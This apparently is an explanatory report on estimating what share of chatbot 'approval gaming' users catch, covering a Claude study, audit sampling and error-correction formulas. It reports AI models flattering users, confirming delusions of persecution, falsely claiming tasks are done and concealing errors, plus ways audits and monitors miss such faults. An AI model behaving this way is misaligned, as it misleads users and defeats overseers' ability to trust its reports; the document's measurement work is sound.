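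The analysis started with 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233, or 7.35%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild distortion of beliefs, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

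When the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. Finally, the team clustered summaries of what Claude and the users had done.

About 1,140 conversations in the sample (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Users visibly adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and visibly acted against their own values in 0.018%.

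About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. An auditor could therefore find more cases by sampling more heavily from personal subjects, then reweighting the results to match the actual mix of subjects.

Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with users, and outright fabrication was rare. In one cluster, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude treated everyday events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most users sought this validation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation continued.

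These cases overlap with flattery and unwarranted confidence. The study deliberately leaves out task failures, such as incorrect code and wrong calculations, so its rates don't measure how often Claude hides errors or falsely claims to have finished a task.

### How accurate the classifications are

To check Opus's ratings, a person labelled 50 English conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for risk factors such as vulnerability and emotional attachment. Opus matched the person's rating exactly for 74% of the 350 labels and was within one level for 96%.

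Being within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If all four levels were equally common, someone who always answered "mild" would be within one level 75% of the time. The count of severe cases also depends on telling severe from moderate. Suppose there are 1,000 severe and 6,000 moderate cases, and the classifier confuses a tenth of each with the other. It would label 900 + 600 = 1,500 cases severe, which is 50% too many. The true numbers are unknown, but the team had 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe for distorted beliefs, so the example is plausible. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

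The filter's accuracy matters less here. On a test set of 5,000 conversations, Haiku removed about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it removed the same share of severe belief cases, the corrected rate would be 0.076% / 0.88 = 0.086%. But this test compared Haiku with Opus, not with people, so it couldn't detect cases that both models misclassified.

### How users rated these conversations

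Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each category with the share across all rated conversations:

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs | Above average |
| Moderate or severe potential to distort values | Above average |
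| Moderate or severe potential to distort actions | Above average |
| User visibly adopted a false belief | Above average |
| User visibly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| User visibly acted against their own values | Well below average |

The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't simply that people give higher ratings to conversations about relationships than to conversations about code.

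The results for false beliefs and regretted actions fit what users wrote. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Users who had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it said things like "it wasn't me".

But these differences partly follow from how the classifier finds its cases. It often identifies a harmful action by the user's regret and can identify an adopted belief by a grateful remark, so it selects unhappy users in the first case and happy users in the second. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ratings are generally better at detecting harmful actions than false beliefs. A user who sends a bad message and never learns it was a mistake may also give Claude a thumbs-up. The evidence for value judgements is even weaker, because the team found no clear examples to check that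 classifier against.

Ratings most likely reflect whether the user has recognised the harm. Users don't notice successful approval gaming, so thumbs-down ratings are a poor way to find it.

### What a thumbs-down is worth

If users rate harmful conversations more favourably than others, a thumbs-down makes it less likely that a conversation is harmful. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 rated conversations are harmful, and that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of these and 70% of the rest. (All of these numbers are invented.)

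| | Harmful | Other | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 1,600 | 68,600 | 2.3% |
| Thumbs-down | 400 | 29,400 | 1.3% |
| All rated | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2.0% |

A reviewer who reads only thumbs-down conversations will find fewer harmful ones than a reviewer who reads the same number at random. Reading all 29,800 thumbs-down conversations would uncover 20% of the harmful ones, whereas a random sample of that size would uncover about 30%. The 400 thumbs-down ratings on harmful conversations could still help the developer discover the problem, but only if someone separates them from the other 29,400.

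The average rating would also be misleading. If a new version of the model had more of these conversations and was otherwise unchanged, its average rating would probably rise. A developer who used the ratings as a reward, as OpenAI did before the April 2025 rollback, could make the problem worse.

Coverage of all conversations would be far lower than 20%, because users rate few of them. Google's developers rated 2% of their conversations with a coding assistant. If Claude users rated the roughly 1,140 severe belief cases in the December sample at the same rate, there would be about 23 ratings. If 20% of these were negative, Anthropic would get about five thumbs-downs, a coverage of 0.4%. This is only an illustration, since Claude users may rate more or less often than Google's developers.

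### Other explanations for the high ratings

People choose whether to rate a conversation, so those who do may differ from other users. The filter kept 21.6% of the 5,000 rated conversations used to test it but only 7.35% of the December sample. Rated conversations seem about three times as likely to involve the personal matters the study looked for, although the two samples cover different periods. People with a strong attachment to Claude may also be more likely to click thumbs-up, in which case the high ratings could come from their general enthusiasm rather than from the distortion itself.

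Self-selection also makes trends hard to interpret. Moderate or severe distortion potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, particularly around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved worse, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. People may also complain less about simple failures as models improve, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common.

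Another limitation is that the ratings apply to whole conversations. A user might have exchanged 100 messages with Claude and clicked thumbs-up because most of them were useful, despite one piece of bad advice.

The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they have no record of regrets users had later. In those cases, the ratings are more favorable than users' eventual opinions.

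A conversation can also have potential for distortion without any approval gaming. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message may get exactly what they wanted and still think so a year later. The classifier can rate that conversation as having potential to distort the user's actions, even though the user's approval is deserved. The cases in which Claude confirmed delusions are much stronger evidence of approval gaming, because the answers were wrong.

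Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and they might have rated an honest one even higher. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this with best-of-*N* selection, in which a reward model scores *N* replies and the highest-scoring one is selected. They used 360 synthetic conversations likely to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Raising *N* to as many as 32 did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies.

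Anthropic had trained that reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result doesn't show what ordinary users would choose. A better test would randomly give consenting users either a validating answer or an honest one, then ask for a rating immediately and again a month later. The ratings would show whether users rated validating answers higher at first, and whether they still did after they had time to see the consequences.

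## Combining planted errors, audits and usage analysis into one estimate

A chatbot developer would want to know what share of approval gaming its users report. None of the seven cases supplies that number.

| Case | Who detects | Source of the denominator | What they caught | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT users | None | The sycophancy, within days; share of instances unknown | The change was sudden and easy to see |
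| Flawed medical papers | BMJ reviewers | Nine planted major errors per paper | 29% | Reviewers may stop once they have enough to reject |
| Faulty chip-design code | Language models | Planted bugs and real failed attempts | 98.2% of planted bugs, 94.4% of real ones | The planted bugs were easier |
| AI scores for teaching videos | People with teaching experience | 26 planted wrong scores | 44% | Viewers could check every planted error from the video |
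| Harm to hospital patients | Hospital staff | Physicians' review of randomly chosen patients | 14% | Reviewers find only harm that left traces in the record |
| ChatGPT audit by Williams and colleagues | Language-model graders | Random sample of conversations | Misbehaviour in about 1% of GPT-5.4's replies; share missed unknown | Graders may have the same blind spots as the model |
| Claude study by Sharma and colleagues | Users who rated conversations | Machine classification of rated conversations | Share unknown; potential distortion drew more thumbs-up than average | Few users rate, and enthusiastic ones may rate more |

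Four of the cases produced a figure for the share of problems caught, but chatbot users weren't the ones catching them. The three cases from real chatbots each lack some of the numbers needed to calculate that share.

A developer could fill this gap because it has both the conversations and the feedback. The calculation is a larger version of the one that gave roughly 12% for Meta's chatbot.

### An audit of a million conversations

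Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations in a week, and users flag 20,000 of them with a thumbs-down or a typed complaint. Public posts don't count as flags. Auditors read a random 500 of the flagged conversations and find approval gaming in 50, or 10%. The other 450 may still be valid complaints about other problems, such as refusals or slow replies. The auditors then read a random 5,000 of the 980,000 unflagged conversations and find approval gaming in 20, or 0.4%.

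flagged and bad: 20,000 × 50/500 = 2,000

unflagged and bad: 980,000 × 20/5,000 = 3,920

coverage = 2,000 / (2,000 + 3,920) = 34%

Lawyers face the same problem when they must find every relevant document among millions for a lawsuit. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) uses this formula for such searches, with retrieved documents in place of flagged conversations.

Bad conversations found in the unflagged sample have to count for more than those found in the flagged sample, because the auditors read one in 40 of the flagged conversations and only one in 196 of the others. Users flagged 50 of the 70 bad conversations that the auditors found, so pooling the two samples without weights would overstate coverage at 71%.

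Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 people who have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among people who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Weighting the results to account for the people who didn't have a biopsy lowers the figure to 57%.

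Their example also shows how much the corrected figure can depend on a few missed cases. It would have been 87% if the biopsies had found one missed case instead of five, and 100% if they had found none.

In the chat audit, each of the 20 unflagged cases represents 196 conversations. Random variation gives the count of 20 a plausible range of about 12 to 31, so users could have missed between 2,400 and 6,050 cases. From this variation alone, coverage could be between about 25% and 46%. Including the uncertainty in the 50 flagged cases lowers the bottom of that range by only about one percentage point.

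Auditors should therefore spend most of their time reading conversations that nobody complained about. In Webber's simulations, putting 80% of the reading into these conversations gave close to the narrowest range in a variety of conditions. Suppose the auditors instead read 5,000 flagged conversations and only 500 unflagged ones. They would expect to find two missed cases, but there is a 13% chance that they would find none and estimate coverage at 100%.

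Small samples can also make the estimate too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 25% of the relevant documents, but the average estimate is 31% when 100 documents are sampled from each group. The usual symmetrical margin of error also works poorly. For one team in a 2009 legal search competition, it gave an upper limit of 107%, while Webber's preferred method gave a range of 45% to 93% around an estimate of 78%.

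### Using a classifier to guide the auditors

Using a classifier can make the estimate more precise for the same amount of reading. Suppose a classifier marks 20,000 of the 980,000 unflagged conversations as suspicious. Auditors read 1,000 of those and 4,000 of the other 960,000, estimate the number of bad conversations in each group, and add the two estimates.

The gain depends on how good the classifier is. Without the classifier, the standard error on the 3,920 missed cases is about 875. It falls to about 700 if the suspicious group contains half of the missed cases, and to about 390 if the group contains 90% of them.

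Auditors also sample the conversations that the classifier passed, so the classifier's mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. This is a big advantage over using the classifier's own count, and a developer who skipped the 4,000 "unsuspicious" conversations to save money would lose it.

For failures too rare to show up in their simulations, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest over-sampling conversations likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skew.

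### Auditors who miss errors

So far we have assumed that the auditors make no mistakes. If they catch only a share of the bad conversations they read, the developer has to divide each count by that share.

When the share is the same in both groups, coverage doesn't change. If auditors catch half of the bad conversations everywhere, the true numbers are 4,000 flagged and 7,840 unflagged, and coverage is still 34%. But suppose they catch 90% of the bad conversations among the flagged ones and 50% among the rest:

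2,000/0.9 = 2,222

3,920/0.5 = 7,840

coverage = 2,222 / (2,222 + 7,840) = 22%

A gap like this is quite likely, because a user's complaint shows the auditor where to look, and the bad conversations without a complaint include those that fooled the user and may fool the auditor too. Hiding the complaints from auditors removes only the first of these causes.

Planted errors can measure the gap without involving any users. The developer alters some transcripts and adds them to the auditors' queue. Auditors are employees or contractors, so they can agree in advance to unannounced tests. For the unflagged group, the planted errors should be the kind that survive selection for approval, since crude ones would overstate how much the auditors catch. If auditors catch 50 of 100 such errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. That uncertainty alone leaves coverage between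 about 18% and 25%.

The test has to follow each planted error to the final count. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used scripted test conversations to study the automated quality check on their company's food-ordering chatbot. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one set of 100 conversations, but the check marked none of the 100 as failed.

The language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of these notes concerned problems with confirming an order or keeping track of the cart, but the scoring form had no category for such problems, so the model nearly always filed them under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail decision then ignored the scores. Testing only whether the model could spot a planted error would have given a reassuring result even though the check was useless.

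### False alarms among the unflagged conversations

Auditors can also mark sound conversations as bad. If they do this to 0.3% of sound conversations, they will produce about 15 false cases in the unflagged sample of 5,000. They found only 20 cases there (0.4%), so most of those could be false alarms. Among the 500 flagged conversations, the same error rate would produce only one or two of the 50 cases. False alarms like these would make users look worse at catching approval gaming than they are.

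The standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. It uses sensitivity, the share of bad conversations that auditors catch, and specificity, the share of sound ones that they correctly pass. The observed rate of bad conversations is a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

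true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the auditors miss nothing but have a specificity of 99.7%, the true rate among unflagged conversations is 0.001/0.997, or about 0.1%. Applying the formula to each group separately gives these results:

| Auditors' errors | Bad, flagged | Bad, unflagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 3,920 | 34% |
| Miss half in both groups | 4,000 | 7,840 | 34% |
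| Miss 10% of flagged and 50% of unflagged cases | 2,222 | 7,840 | 22% |
| 0.3% false alarms, no misses | 1,946 | 983 | 66% |
| 0.3% false alarms, plus 10% and 50% misses | 2,163 | 1,972 | 52% |

The same audit result is therefore consistent with users catching anywhere from a fifth to two thirds of approval gaming. This range is wider than the one from random sampling, and reading more conversations won't narrow it.

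The developer would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely to choose between the rows. If the auditors wrongly mark three of 1,000 conversations known to be sound, their true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Coverage is 37% at the lower rate if the auditors miss nothing, while at the higher rate the formula gives a negative number of missed cases.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows how imprecise the correction can be on real data. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

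Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. Some researchers replace such results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a classifier that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The classifier's measured specificity was 96.8%, so the corrected rate is zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. In the chat audit, the same practice would change 0.4% to zero and coverage to 100%.

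*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and includes uncertainty about the grader's error rates in the margin of error. In one example, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for a range 10 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare two models' accuracy, but it is far too wide to measure a problem found in 0.4% of conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable with a weak grader, because the denominator of the formula is then close to zero.

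For rare problems, a second review is more practical. A more careful reviewer, with time to run the code or look up the sources, rereads every conversation the first auditors marked as bad, which is only 70 in this design. Suppose this reviewer overturns the bad mark on 15 of the 20 unflagged conversations and one of the 50 flagged ones. The estimates become 1,960 caught and 980 missed, so coverage is 67%. The range is still wide, about 46% to 86%, because only five missed cases remain in the sample.

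The second reviewer can make mistakes too, and rereading the marked conversations doesn't recover anything the first auditors missed. The planted errors should therefore go through both reviews, and the sensitivity should be the share that both reviews catch.

### A separate figure for each form

An overall coverage figure can hide large differences between forms of approval gaming. Suppose, ignoring auditors' errors again, that all the cases in the audit are either false claims of completion or concealed errors:

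| Form | Found among 500 flagged | Found among 5,000 unflagged | Estimated caught | Estimated missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of completion | 40 | 4 | 1,600 | 784 | 67% |
| Concealed errors | 10 | 16 | 400 | 3,136 | 11% |
| Both | 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 3,920 | 34% |

The overall figure of 34% doesn't describe either form, and it changes with how common each form is. If the next version of the model made twice as many false claims of completion and users were just as observant, overall coverage would rise to 43%, and a developer looking only at the total might mistake the increase for progress.

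Splitting the cases makes each estimate less precise. With four unflagged cases, coverage of false completion claims could be from about 44% to 88%. The range for concealed errors is 7% to 18%, so even this audit would be large enough to show that users are much worse at catching concealed errors. It wouldn't be large enough for five forms of approval gaming if some were rare. In that case, the developer should report a range or the number of cases found.

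Auditors' sensitivity also needs to be measured separately for each form of approval gaming. Zhang and colleagues found that their automated judge was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that required comparing several turns. A coding agent's false claim that it finished a task often belongs to the harder group, because the evidence against it may appear many steps earlier.

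### Planting errors in live conversations

A developer may also want to check the audit by testing users directly. Airports do this with the staff who screen baggage. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe X-ray machines that show screeners artificial but realistic images of threats during routine work. If a screener doesn't react within a set time, a message says they missed a planted image. Screeners also get a message when they find one or raise an alarm when the machine hasn't planted anything.

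The immediate message is worth copying, but chatbot users haven't taken a job that involves looking for errors. Users who consent to share their data, as WildChat's did, haven't thereby agreed to receive wrong answers. The developer should recruit a panel of people who opt in, tell them that some answers over the next few months will contain deliberate errors, and let them leave at any time.

Errors should be planted only in low-stakes content, such as film trivia or a summary of an article the user supplied. Medical questions, legal and financial advice, conversations with someone in crisis, and code that could delete data should be off limits. A classifier would have to check the topic before an error is planted, and if the classification is uncertain, the user should get the ordinary answer.

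The correction should identify the error and give the right answer. It should appear as soon as the user rates the answer, replies or tries to copy it, and within a couple of minutes in any case. Because the correction comes so soon, the test measures only what people catch on a first reading, and someone who would have discovered the error the next day counts as having missed it.

With 300 planted errors and coverage near 34%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. But panel members know to expect errors, and volunteers may be unusually careful, so their coverage is probably higher than ordinary users'. If the panel catches fewer errors than the audit suggests, the developer should suspect the audit or the choice of planted errors.

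Low-stakes tests also leave out the subjects where approval gaming could do the most harm. People may check a medical answer more carefully than a film fact, or trust it more because they can't judge it. Researchers can study this with volunteers and invented patients, as the trials with doctors did.

### Whether a few reports are enough

A developer could object that it doesn't need any of this, because a few user reports are enough to show that a fault exists and to start fixing it. Employees' reports worked this way in *Phishing in Organizations*.

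*FOMO* (2021) sets out a more formal version of this argument for legal search. Suppose lawyers have found 100,000 relevant documents (80%) and missed 25,000. If a topic appears in none of the documents they found, then with 95% confidence it appears in no more than about one in 33,000 relevant documents. A topic that rare has a 53% chance of appearing among the missed documents. The paper multiplies this by the remaining 5% to get a 2.6% chance that the lawyers have missed a topic entirely. If they had found only 60% of the documents, the chance would be 4.3%.

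These numbers are less reassuring than they look, because each is 5% multiplied by a probability and so can't exceed 5% even if the lawyers find almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that a topic is equally common among found and missed documents, meaning that the search is no worse at finding some topics than others. But users are much worse at finding some kinds of approval gaming than others. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022), which also estimates the chance of a new topic among the missed documents, still concludes that confidence in the search depends mainly on the share of documents found.

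The objection is right that one good report can be enough to start an investigation, but it fails for later decisions, such as which problem to fix first. In the example with two forms of approval gaming, users report 1,600 false claims of completion and 400 concealed errors, so a developer who ranks problems by complaints would fix the false claims first, even though there are more concealed errors in total (3,536 against 2,384).

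The developer also needs coverage to judge whether a fix worked. If complaints about concealed errors fell from 400 to 200 but coverage fell from 11% to 5%, the number of these errors would have risen from about 3,600 to 4,000.

### Published figures as targets

No AI developer appears to have published the share of any form of approval gaming that its users catch. The nearest comparison comes from OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents inside the company. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says its automated monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with other incidents. The reverse figure, the share of the monitor's confirmed finds that employees had reported, would be a first step towards measuring how much users catch.

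If developers published coverage figures, they would have an incentive to raise them, including in some ways that wouldn't help users. The easiest of these is to audit less. Webber describes a "perverse incentive" for people evaluating their own searches to draw small samples, because a small sample may contain no missed documents and make the search look perfect.

Publishing the lower end of the range reverses this incentive. Suppose the auditors find no missed cases. If they read 500 unflagged conversations, the missed rate could still be as high as 0.6%, so the developer could claim coverage of only about 25%. If they read 5,000, the developer could claim 77%.

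A developer could also choose auditors who overlook concealed errors, which would hide the difference between 34% and 22% in the earlier example. An outside organisation could prevent this by planting errors in the audit queue and publishing how many the auditors caught. A developer could also count every rephrased request as a flag, which would raise coverage without revealing much about quality. Reporting the share of flagged conversations that were actually bad would expose this.

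Coverage rises when a model commits more faults that users catch, even though this doesn't reduce the number they miss. In the example, extra false claims of completion raised coverage from 34% to 43%. Developers should therefore publish the estimated number of missed cases per million conversations next to the percentage.

Some attempts to hit the target would be welcome, such as making complaints easier to file or having the model show its test results so that users can check a claim of success. If the developer kept the figure secret, people inside the company could still treat it as a target, but outsiders couldn't check how they had met it.

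Registering the definitions, sample sizes and formulas before the audit would leave less room to adjust them afterwards. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how this can work. Williams and colleagues had registered the rate of fabricated facts in GPT-5.2 as 74 per 100,000 replies, when the correct figure was 267.7. The mistake made their method look better than it was, and they corrected it in print.
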